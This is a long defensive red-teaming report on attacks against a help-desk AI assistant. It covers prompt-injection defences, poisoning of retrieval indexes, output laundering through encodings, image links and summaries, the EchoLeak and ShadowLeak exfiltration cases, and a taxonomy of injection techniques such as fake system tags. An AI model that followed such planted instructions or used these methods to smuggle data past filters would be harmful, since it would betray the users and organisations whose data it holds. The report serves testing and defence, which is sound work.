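User confirmation covers some of these cases by making a person approve each sensitive call. The Stack, a technology news site, reports tests by GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin in which Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best but could still be tricked reliably. He concluded that users still need to monitor the model's actions. Confirmation must show the recipient and the content to help against altered arguments, because an employee who did ask for an e-mail will approve a box labeled only "Send e-mail?" Frequent requests also teach people to approve without reading. The Copilot flaw shows that the agent must also be unable to switch the confirmation off.

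### Separating control from data

CaMeL, a design from Debenedetti and colleagues, makes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns values such as a date or a summary. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can block private data from going to an unapproved address.

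If an employee asks for a summary of the open tickets, the plan has steps to fetch and summarise the tickets but no step to send an e-mail. A sentence in the printer ticket cannot add that step, though it can still distort the summary. CaMeL also has trouble with requests whose steps depend on what the agent finds, such as "do whatever ticket 118 needs".

In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL let no attacks through, but the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 20% and it used about five times as many tokens. They were comparing CaMeL with a defence of their own, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

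Three other systems give the agent more freedom and check its actions along the way. Progent tests each tool call against explicit rules about permitted tools and arguments. A developer can write the rules, or a model can derive them from the user's request. DRIFT first plans the expected calls and sets limits on their arguments. It then checks any departure from that plan and removes conflicting instructions from the context. *ROPE* (2026) presents Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, which bases its rules on where data came from.

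A model that writes the rules can make them too loose or too strict. If the rules for a ticket summary allow any e-mail, the printer attack still works. If they allow only one ticket lookup, the assistant cannot finish an ordinary summary.

### Testing what caused a call

AttriGuard, the defence He and colleagues developed, checks whether a proposed call depends on instructions in outside data. It makes a copy of the data, weakens anything in it that could act as an instruction, and repeats the agent's latest step with that copy. AttriGuard allows the original call if the agent proposes a similar one again, and blocks it if the new call is missing or substantially different.

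If an employee asks only for a summary, the call that mails the record should disappear once the sentence in the ticket no longer works as an instruction. If the employee asks the assistant to mail the summary to a colleague, the call that mails it should remain, because the employee requested it. The repeated step uses the same earlier history as the original, so random differences in previous steps cannot explain a change. AttriGuard compares the meaning of the two calls, so it allows small differences in wording but should still catch a changed recipient.

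In tests with fixed attacks on four models, AttriGuard let none through. Ordinary performance fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. An attacker who knew the defence and could revise the attack many times succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Such attackers succeeded 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

AttriGuard offers no guarantee, because the agent's own model still produces the repeated step. It also excludes cases in which the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent does, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. In such cases, the harmful call is what the user asked for, and only a limit on permissions would stop it.

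### Replaying successful injections against three defences

Damianakis and Psounis tested three defenses, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, with injections that had worked on an undefended agent. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections for AgentDojo tasks, an adaptive attack had single-digit success rates against each of them. The AutoDojo and ROPE papers both list X. Ma as first author, so an outside test is a useful check.

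Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences on Qwen3.6-35B. For each AgentDojo scenario in which their red-teaming system, AutoPI, had successfully attacked this model, they took one successful injection and replayed it once, unchanged, with each defence in place. All three defences supported 351 of these scenarios.

| Defence | Injections that succeeded again |
|---|---|
| Progent | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
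| ROPE | 8.3% |

These rates are a lower bound on what AutoPI could achieve against the defences, because it found the injections with no defence in place and did not revise or replace those that failed in the replay. A real attacker could look for a call that the rules allow, or change the arguments of an expected one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which attackers with full access to the model adapted to eight agent defences and raised their success rate above 50% against every one. CaMeL is harder to test in this way because it makes its plan without reading the injection, so rewriting the injection cannot add a step.

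The defences also lowered benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, by 18 to 32 percentage points. A help desk agent that handled 80% of requests before would handle between 48% and 62% afterwards. Some injections, like the ordinary tasks, may have failed because the agent could no longer complete the steps. A help desk could limit the loss by applying the strict rules only to tool calls that send data outside or that nobody can undo, and not to searches of the manuals.

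## How does a tainted document reach the model (retrieval taint)?

In retrieval taint, an attacker writes or alters a document so that the search step adds it to the model's context. Researchers usually call this corpus poisoning or knowledge corruption, where the corpus is the collection of documents the system searches. A planted ticket reaches the help-desk assistant as soon as an employee asks for the day's open tickets, but a planted manual page reaches it only if the search picks that page out of thousands. The poisoned agent memories described under few-shot contamination depend on the same kind of search.

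### How the search picks passages

The application prepares its index before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into short passages called chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When an employee asks a question, the application converts the question into a vector too and copies the chunks with the closest vectors, often three to five of them, into the model's context.

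A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the chunk's vector, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

Suppose k is three, and the best chunks for a question about password resets score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74. A tester adds a page with a chunk that scores 0.77. It displaces the chunk at 0.74, because it only has to outscore the weakest of the three. If the displaced chunk contained the correct steps, those steps don't reach the model. Three planted chunks at 0.80 would leave just one genuine chunk in the context.

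### The two conditions for an attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text must meet. The text must be among the top k results retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, so Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

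The chance of success for a given question is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

If the search returns a planted page for 40% of test questions, and the page changes half of those answers, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. A test log should record both rates, because a low retrieval rate may rise when someone changes the search index, while the rate of changed answers depends on the model and its prompt.

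PoisonedRAG was the first attack to target both conditions. The attacker could neither read the document collection nor query the model. In one test, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. A large index is therefore little protection. However, the attacker has to choose the questions in advance and write separate texts for each.

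*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that an attacker could manipulate answers with only one poisoned text per question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much weaker when the system split documents into chunks and used a second model to re-rank the results. Splitting can separate the words that match the question from the words that carry the false answer. An attack designed for the whole process did substantially better, so chunking mainly stops attackers who haven't planned for it.

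A text can also be scored as meeting both conditions without changing the answer. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) counted a passage as successful if it matched the question better than the genuine passage and made the correct answer less probable. They reran a version of PoisonedRAG that had access to the search model, and 89.8% of its passages met both criteria, yet GPT-4o answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% without an attack. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 45% in one setting, below the 67% that GPT-4o achieved with no documents. PoisonedRAG's 97% therefore applies to one set-up, and a red team should judge success by the final answers.

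### False content and planted instructions

A tainted document can mislead the model or give it instructions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, similarly distinguishes misleading evidence from prompt injection.

At the help desk, a tester might plant a page stating that employees reset passwords by calling a made-up phone extension. If the assistant repeats the number, it is following its developer's instruction to answer from the manuals. Another page might contain a command to e-mail a ticket record. That command works only if the model treats data as an instruction, as in any indirect injection.

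Pages with false content and pages with planted instructions need different defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents, or restricting its e-mail tool, does not stop it from repeating a false phone number. Zou and colleagues point out that detectors find planted instructions quite reliably, whereas a false statement looks like any other sentence in a manual. To test for false content, the tester checks whether the answer gives the invented extension as a fact; to test for planted instructions, the tester looks for the marker word or checks the test mailbox.

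### Combining keyword and vector search

Many systems combine vector search with BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether the combination also keeps planted documents out. The combined score is

score(q, d) = α·v(q, d) + (1 − α)·b(q, d)

where v is the vector score, b is the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance. With α = 0.5, a planted document that scores 1.0 on vectors but only 0.2 on keywords gets 0.60. A genuine document with 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.75 and ranks above it.

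The collection held 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security specialists. Each of the 50 attacks planted two documents, one mostly legitimate and one carrying harmful advice, such as how to switch off login checks. An automated search replaced words in each document to move its vector towards the desired position. Thornton measured co-retrieval, where both documents appeared in the top five results for the target question. To succeed overall, an attack also had to be stealthy, with its documents retrieved for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

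| Search | Attack optimised for | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector only | Vector search | 38% | 6% |
| Combined | Vector search | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | Both kinds of search | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton concludes that combined search makes attacks significantly harder, citing a fall from 38% to between 20% and 44%. That comparison mixes two measures, since 38% is co-retrieval and 20–44% is overall success. On either measure alone, attackers who optimised for both kinds of search did better than the original attackers did against vector search. However, the attacks in the last row ran on a sample of 2,000 documents, where a planted document has far fewer competitors, and Thornton did not try them against vector search alone. The results therefore show that combined search stops attackers who ignore it, but not how much it hinders those who plan for it.

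Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or less, which gives keywords at least half the weight, is also doubtful. Attackers who optimised for both searches succeeded in 44% of trials at 0.3, 36% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.7. The simpler attack failed at all three settings. With 25 trials per setting, these differences are uncertain, but they favour 0.7.

Thornton then put the planted pairs directly into the contexts of five models, with 15 scenarios each. The attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% on Llama 4. A separate judge model found safety violations in only 7% of Claude's answers. The success measure matched patterns and words from the harmful document, so it may have counted answers that mentioned the advice without endorsing it.

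### Documents that repeat the question

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, got planted documents past a combined search without optimising them. The documents contained the user's question followed by unrelated text. For each of 623 questions from a scientific and a medical collection, they planted five documents, about 0.1% of each collection. At least one planted document reached the top ten for every scientific question and for 91% of the medical ones. A modern embedding model used alone was no safer, with rates of 99% to 100%.

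Thornton had also tried adding keywords to the planted documents, and all 25 variants failed. However, Thornton's attack needed two documents in the top five, whereas Sung and colleagues needed one in the top ten. Thornton's added keywords also made up at most 15% of the text, and Sung and colleagues' combined search used an older semantic method. For a help desk, where one misleading page can be enough, the one-document criterion is closer to the actual risk.

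Attackers rarely know the exact wording of a question, so Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who know only some of its words. On 162 long scientific questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and documents with four words did so 89.5% of the time. Help-desk questions are often short, so an attacker who guesses "reset" and "password" may already have all the important words.

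These figures cover retrieval only. The planted documents also did not push out all the genuine ones. The share of scientific questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%, so the model would often receive genuine text alongside the planted text and might still answer correctly.

### Jailbreak prompts in a system with retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

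Harmful passages explain only part of the increase. When the retrieved passages were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect this happens because summarising sources differs too much from the situations in safety training.

Jailbreak prompts showed the opposite effect. An and colleagues tested two established methods of generating them and found that prompts that worked on a model alone failed once retrieval was added. Optimising the prompts to account for the retrieved documents only partly helped. A jailbreak prompt is also a search query, so changing its wording can retrieve different documents from those the attacker prepared for.

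A test of the bare model can therefore miss plain questions that become unsafe with documents, and it can flag prompts that no longer work in the product. The help-desk team should test both plain questions and jailbreak prompts with the real index connected, and log which chunks the search returns for each. A failed jailbreak is also weak evidence of safety, because the next index update may change the documents it retrieves. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but prompts still determine what the search returns.

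### Planted instructions on the open web

An assistant that searches the web draws on an index that anyone can add pages to. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After manual checks, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight per million) across just 285 hosts.

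Site operators had placed 81% of these on their own sites, so most are not attacks on the sites' visitors. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. The largest group is meant to make a program produce rubbish. Thousands of others forbid the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text, or are designed to expose visiting bots. About 1,500 promote a product, source or person, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

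Few injections work on a model that is simply summarising the page. In tests of 100 injections on 13 models, the models complied 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Small models complied with 8% of the plain-text cases. Converting a page to plain text removes the HTML that shows a passage is hidden from human readers, so an application that does this before indexing pages may make injections more effective. Part of the difference arose because some pages were too long for some models in HTML form.

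The 32% rise in malicious injections mentioned earlier comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Google repeated a scan of the same public archive, searching for known phrases, classifying the results with a Gemini model and having humans do a final check. The malicious category covers data theft and destructive commands. Google describes the attacks as unsophisticated. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could come from a few pages.

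Both scans probably undercount planted instructions, because they search for familiar wording and the archive omits most social media. Neither can detect false content, since a page with a wrong phone number contains no suspicious phrase. The scans show that planted instructions are common enough for a web-searching assistant to encounter some, but they don't measure how often anyone poisons a company's own index.

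### Filters on retrieved documents

A filter can remove suspicious chunks before they reach the model. One kind measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, because optimised documents often contain odd strings of words. Zou and colleagues found perplexity filtering insufficient against PoisonedRAG. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which presents an attack designed to preserve natural meaning, reports that lightweight filters alone didn't stop it. The best protection combined checks during retrieval with steps that limit how much any single passage can affect the answer. Using extra models to re-rank and check passages makes each question slower and more expensive to answer.

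Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that contain nearly all the important words of the question. This removed every document that repeated the full question, but an attacker can leave some words out. A stricter rule catches more of those documents but also discards more genuine ones, because a good answer shares words with the question. A manual page headed "How do I reset my password?" would be among the first discarded. Re-ranking results for variety, another common technique, did not reduce the number of questions for which a planted document got through.

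Monitoring is an alternative to blocking. Thornton flagged documents that the search returned mostly for sensitive questions and rarely for ordinary ones. At one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, the method produced about seven alerts a day on the security forum, few enough for a person to review. It caught only 17% of the planted documents there, compared with 67% in a collection of encyclopedia articles. A company's technical manuals probably resemble the forum more than the encyclopedia, so the help desk should expect the lower rate until it has measured its own.

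### Source vetting

The help desk can also control who writes to the index. It could accept only manuals from named departments, have a second person approve each change, and keep customers' tickets out. Unlike most other defences, these controls address false content as well as planted instructions.

Vetting takes staff time and delays corrections. Leaving out tickets also keeps the assistant from finding a fix that a colleague recorded last week. Zou and colleagues note that an insider could plant a text in a private collection, and cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Reviewers also have to approve each changed version of a document. If the index copies a supplier's web page every night, a reviewer who approved the page in March has not approved the version that the assistant reads in October. A red team can test this by changing an approved page in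 staging and checking whether the new text enters the index without a review.

### Taint tracking and information-flow control

Taint tracking is a software security technique for limiting what untrusted data can influence, given that some will get in. The system labels data with its origin when it arrives and keeps that label on the data and everything derived from it. The programming language Perl has long offered a taint mode, which stops a program from using outside text in a system command until the programmer has checked it.

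For an agent, the basic rule is that an output inherits the labels of all its inputs:

L(output) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ … ∪ L(inputₙ)

If the assistant reads a company manual and a supplier's web page, its answer carries both labels. If it then tries to e-mail a ticket record to the supplier, the application blocks the call because it carries the "supplier" label, and the rules don't allow supplier text to trigger outside mail. The application doesn't have to recognise the planted sentence or determine whether the model followed it.

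Information-flow control extends this by labeling each piece of data with who could have influenced it (integrity) and who may see it (confidentiality). Integrity rules stop a web page from triggering a sensitive action, and confidentiality rules stop a private ticket from leaving the company, whatever prompted the message.

The main difficulty is that labels spread. Anything in a model's context can influence any word of its output, so one chunk from outside marks everything the model writes afterwards. If an employee asks the assistant to read a supplier's page and then e-mail the supplier a question, the message is blocked even though the request is legitimate. Developers can reduce the problem by having a separate model read the outside text, as CaMeL does, but this lowers performance and uses more tokens, as already described. They can also ask the employee to approve blocked calls,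 which adds interruptions.

Damianakis and Psounis note that the guarantees of such designs cover only attacks on the flow of control and data. False content therefore remains a problem. Every rule allows the invented extension to pass from a manual page to an employee who asked a question. The labels still help if the application displays them, because an employee who sees that an unknown author edited the page yesterday has a reason to check the number.

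Labels also fail if the system loses them. The tester can plant a harmless instruction in a labelled page, have the assistant save a summary of the page in a ticket, and open that ticket in a new session. If the ticket lacks the page's label, the application will treat the planted text as the company's own.

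## How does harmful or stolen content pass as ordinary output (output laundering)?

In output laundering, harmful or stolen content leaves a system in a form, or through a channel, that the recipient treats as ordinary. The recipient can be a filter, a browser, a database, another model or the person reading the answer.

The nearest established term is improper output handling, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, cleaning and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. Output laundering is an attack that sometimes exploits this weakness in an application. It also includes disguising content to get past a filter that does check the output.

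The risk has moved down the list. It ranked second as "insecure output handling" in OWASP's *LLM02*, and fifth under its present name in 2025. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, this edition keeps the name but ranks the risk tenth. Leaks still rank high on the list under another heading, sensitive information disclosure, which is now second.

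### Changing the surface that a filter inspects

A filter on outgoing text might look for forbidden words, for the format of a ticket number, or for anything that a model classifies as harmful. Translating, summarising or encoding the text can get it past the filter while the recipient can still recover the content. The attacker needs a transformation g for which

F(x) = block, F(g(x)) = pass, and r(g(x)) ≈ x

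where x is the content, F is the filter and r is whatever the recipient does to recover x. A good translation preserves nearly everything. A summary loses detail, but one sentence may contain all that the attacker wanted. The target model performs the transformation itself, so the attacker only has to get it to comply.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this on GPT-4o. Their agent held a made-up secret and read a web page that told it to send the secret out, either plainly or in one of five simple encodings. With no filter, the agent leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched outgoing requests for the exact secret lowered this only to 50.0%. A filter that decoded all five encodings before searching stopped every leak. Rahman and Kim then tried three encodings that the filter was not built to decode, and one of them got past it every time.

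A red team's judge can fail in the same way. If it searches outgoing mail only for the unique string in a fake record, it will miss a leak that the assistant has encoded or paraphrased, and the attack will be wrongly logged as a failure. The judge therefore has to recognise more transformations than the filter under test. To catch a summary, a person or a judge model has to compare the mail with the record.

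### Output that another program runs or displays

Many applications pass a model's output to a program that acts on it. For example, a browser might display an answer, a database might run a query, or a server might run a script. If the program doesn't check the output first, anyone who can influence the model can also influence the program. One result OWASP lists is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser.

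Suppose the help desk shows the assistant's ticket summaries on a managers' dashboard. A customer puts a script in a ticket, the assistant quotes it in the summary, and a manager's browser runs it. The developers may have cleaned everything that customers type but not the assistant's text, because it came from inside the company. A tester can check for this harmlessly by putting a marker word in HTML bold tags in a ticket. If the word appears in bold on the dashboard, the browser is interpreting the model's output as code.

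Links and images can also carry data out, because a web address can include extra text that the receiving server logs. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing e-mail led the assistant to search the user's inbox and put the results into a link in invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

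### A summary that loses its source

When a model summarises untrusted text, the summary may not show where its content came from. The next model to read the summary may then trust a request from the untrusted text because it appears to come from the first model.

Suppose the help desk adds a second model that reads new tickets and writes a short note on each. The assistant, which has the e-mail tool, works from these notes.

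1. The tester's ticket describes a broken printer and asks for a copy of the record to go to the test mailbox.
2. The note-writing model summarises the ticket accurately, including the request. It has no e-mail tool and takes no other action.
3. The application saves the note with the model as its author. Nothing in the note shows that the request came from an outside customer.
4. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's notes. The assistant treats the request as an internal instruction and mails the record.

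The first model worked correctly, and the assistant might have ignored the same request in a raw ticket, so both models could pass when tested separately. An injection filter might also have caught the stranger's original wording, but the summary replaces it.

Under the vendor rules that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, a message from another agent has no more authority than a web page. But the help desk's system prompt can delegate authority to the notes, as it can to the manuals.

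Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model includes the request in 60% of its notes and the assistant acts on 20% of those notes. The attack then succeeds 12% of the time, even if the assistant acts on only 1% of raw tickets. A red team should compare runs of the same ticket with and without the summarising step.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined retrieval taint, prompt injection and output laundering. Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. An outsider could not use Copilot but could send an employee an e-mail. A research team at Aim Security discovered the flaw, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

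| What happened | Family | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's search retrieved an outside e-mail written to match many everyday office questions. | Retrieval taint | The separation between outside mail and company documents |
| The e-mail addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. | Prompt injection | Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions |
| The model followed the e-mail and picked out sensitive data from the rest of its context. | Prompt injection | The separation between untrusted instructions and private data |
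| The answer contained an image whose address included the data, written in a less common format. | Output laundering | The filter that removes outside links |
| The browser loaded the image through a Microsoft Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server. | Output laundering | The browser's list of approved sites |
| The answer did not cite the e-mail, because the e-mail asked the recipient not to refer to it. | Output laundering | The display of sources |

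The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, which is why the discoverers call the attack "zero-click". Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Its main advance over the 2024 Copilot flaw was that it needed no click. If Microsoft had blocked only the Teams route, a version with a clickable link would still have worked.

Aim's team reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5 (high). Microsoft's score is higher because it counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and some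 loss of data integrity.

Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that several safeguards in a widely used product could fail together, but not that criminals used the chain. Ravia also gives no success rate for the attack. Aim developed a commercial defence against this type of attack.

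The official classification has also changed. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as command injection. Microsoft's current record puts it in a broader category, failure to neutralise special elements in "output used by a downstream component". That description fits output laundering, but the category covers injection flaws in general, so it does not show which failure Microsoft considered decisive.

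### Leaks that look like part of the task

A leak can also look ordinary to the model that carries it out. In the main experiment of *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim told an agent not to send its secret to any host except one, then asked it to summarise a web page. The attacker controlled only the page. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a clean one.

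Ten types of openly worded attack each failed in all 20 trials against GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim then tested seven versions that recast the same leak as a routine technical step or gave the destination a name resembling the trusted host's. Success rates for these versions ranged from 0% to 100%, with two at 100%. Recasting also greatly raised the success rate on four of the five other models. The exception, Mistral 7B, had already leaked in 26% of the openly worded trials.

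Small changes in wording had a large effect. Five rewordings of one of the strongest versions succeeded 52% of the time on average, but their rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. However, 13 new pages that Rahman and Kim wrote around different pretexts failed in all 130 trials. The attack therefore takes little effort with a working template, but may be hard without one.

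Removing the instruction to protect the secret raised the attack success rate from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model was following what looked like part of its task, rather than overcoming a reluctance to disclose the secret. Forbidding the agent to transmit the secret "in any form" stopped every recast attack in 120 trials. When the prohibition named only specific actions, attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time.

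All six models date from 2024 or earlier (OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024), so these rates are a poor guide to current models. They also did not apply to the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. Rahman and Kim could not determine why, since the product may use a different model, extra filters or a stricter system prompt.

The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on openly worded attacks. A help-desk team that gets a 0% success rate with a direct request for a ticket record should also try versions that present the test mailbox as a normal part of the ticket process.

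### Escaping and validating output

The basic remedy is to treat a model's output like text from a stranger, even when the model belongs to the company. Before displaying the output, the application escapes it by replacing characters that have a special meaning, so that the browser shows them as text. Parameterised queries similarly keep a database from reading values as commands. Validation rejects anything outside an expected format, such as a ticket priority other than "low", "normal" or "high".

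These steps protect the programs that receive the output but don't assess its meaning. A stolen record written in plain sentences contains nothing to escape, and a made-up phone extension can have a valid format. Validation also fails if two programs interpret the same text differently. In EchoLeak, the display recognised a link format that Copilot's filter missed. Showing answers as plain text avoids this, but employees lose working links to the manuals.

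A guard model can also check for harmful meaning. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents one that reads conversations and records of an agent's tool calls. But a printer ticket is not harmful in itself, so the help desk's guard model would also need information about who is allowed to receive it.

Checking the incoming text can catch some leaks that an output filter misses. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o-mini look for instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 30 pages that used the unanticipated encodings. The model's prompt described this type of attack, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

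### Restricting destinations

An allow-list lets the system contact only approved destinations, whatever the message contains. In Rahman and Kim's set-up, a leak means sending the secret to any other host, so the list stops every leak by definition, even if the secret is encoded in a new way. The list also blocks legitimate messages to unapproved destinations.

The guarantee depends on what the approved destinations do with the data. EchoLeak bypassed the browser's list because an approved Microsoft service forwarded requests to other sites. At the help desk, the ticket system is an obvious destination to approve, but customers can read the replies to their own tickets. An attacker could ask the assistant to paste another customer's record into a reply to the attacker's ticket, without sending data to an unapproved address. A red team should check who can read or redirect data at each approved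 destination.

### Keeping the source attached

In the two-model help desk, the application should label each note with the name and status of the person who opened the ticket, because a model can leave them out. A note that combines five tickets needs all five labels, as in taint tracking. Rahman and Kim recommend this approach where destinations must stay open, since a label can follow a secret through any encoding. They did not test it, and a company that rents a closed product usually cannot add it.

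A list of sources helps employees only if the attacker cannot edit it. In EchoLeak, the attacker could keep the e-mail out of the citations because Copilot followed an instruction in the e-mail not to mention it. The application could instead list every document that the search returned, although employees may ignore a long list.

Reddy and Gujral propose excluding outside content unless the user asks for it, which would have stopped EchoLeak at the search step. This restriction suits an assistant for internal documents better than a help desk, which has to combine customers' tickets with company manuals.

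A stricter defense is to separate the secret from the untrusted text. Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version of CaMeL on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model that read the page never held the secret. None of 80 recast attacks succeeded, and the system produced adequate summaries of nine out of ten clean pages. With SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injections, 32.5% of the attacks succeeded. Each task involved only one decision and a plan that did not depend on the page, so the test probably understates the drawbacks of separation.

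### Checking actions as well as words

An answer can look harmless while data leaves by another route, so the application also has to check its actions before taking them. For example, it can check whether an e-mail's recipient is allowed to see the ticket. This catches some leaks that a search of the text would miss.

In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot never called a tool to send it, so checking only the agent's tool calls would not have stopped the attack. The check has to cover every request that displaying an answer can trigger. To test this, a red team can plant an instruction to show an image from its own test server, then look for a request in that server's log.

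Where the check runs also matters. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden instructions in an e-mail to make the agent send inbox data to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's device logs might show no sign of it. In such a product, the provider has to block or record the request.

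Checks on individual actions can also miss a leak, because an agent could split a secret across several requests that each look harmless. Rahman and Kim warn of this risk but tested only one action at a time, so a help-desk team should include a test that asks for a fake record in parts.

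## Do the six families cover the known attacks?

The six families leave out attacks that run up a system's costs, and they have no name for instructions inside images or for the strings of odd tokens that numerical optimisation produces. They also overlap, because some are named for how an attack is delivered, some for how it is built and some for its effect.

### Recording delivery, construction and goal separately

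Suppose a tester adds a paragraph imitating a system notice to the help desk's manual page on password resets. It instructs the assistant to end its answer with an image whose web address contains an encoded fake ticket record. When an employee asks about passwords, the assistant includes the image in its answer, and the employee's browser sends the record to the tester's server when it loads the image.

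The altered page is retrieval taint, the imitated notice is a role flip, and the image is output laundering. These labels describe what happened but don't show what to change next. The tester can find that in a record with one entry per property.

| Property | This attack | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A manual page that the search returns for password questions | The same text in a ticket |
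| Construction | An imitated system notice | The same request as a plain sentence |
| Goal | Get a fake record to a test server | Get a marker word into the answer |

If the attack fails, the next tests help show why. If the same text works in a ticket, the model is vulnerable, and the search may not have returned the page. If a plain sentence works where the notice failed, the model may have learned to distrust imitated notices but not planted instructions in general. If the page gets the model to output the marker word but not the leak, the model follows the page, and either the request itself or a check on the output stopped the attack.

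Separate entries also show how much a team has not tested. Four delivery routes, six constructions and three goals make 72 combinations, and a team that has run one test for each family may have tried only six of them.

### PIAtlas, a taxonomy of constructions

PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies prompt injections only by how they are constructed. They keep the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They found six, one for each of the model's decisions described under prompt injection, and made each a class. The classes contain 34 techniques, which are divided into 131 sub-techniques.

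They also merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Their findings about classes are based on only 8,663 templates, which a language model labelled. Of these, 4,663 come from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people revised their attacks against a defended e-mail assistant.

The examples below show what a ticket's request for the marker word could look like in each class. A template can belong to several classes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

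| Class | What the attacker changes | Example in a ticket | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | It tells the assistant to drop its current task. | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | It contains a fake system tag. | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | It makes the request in another language. | 5% | 69% |
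| Social engineering | The reason to comply | It claims that a deadline is about to pass. | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | It describes the exchange as a game. | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | It dictates the first words of the answer. | 8% | 12% |

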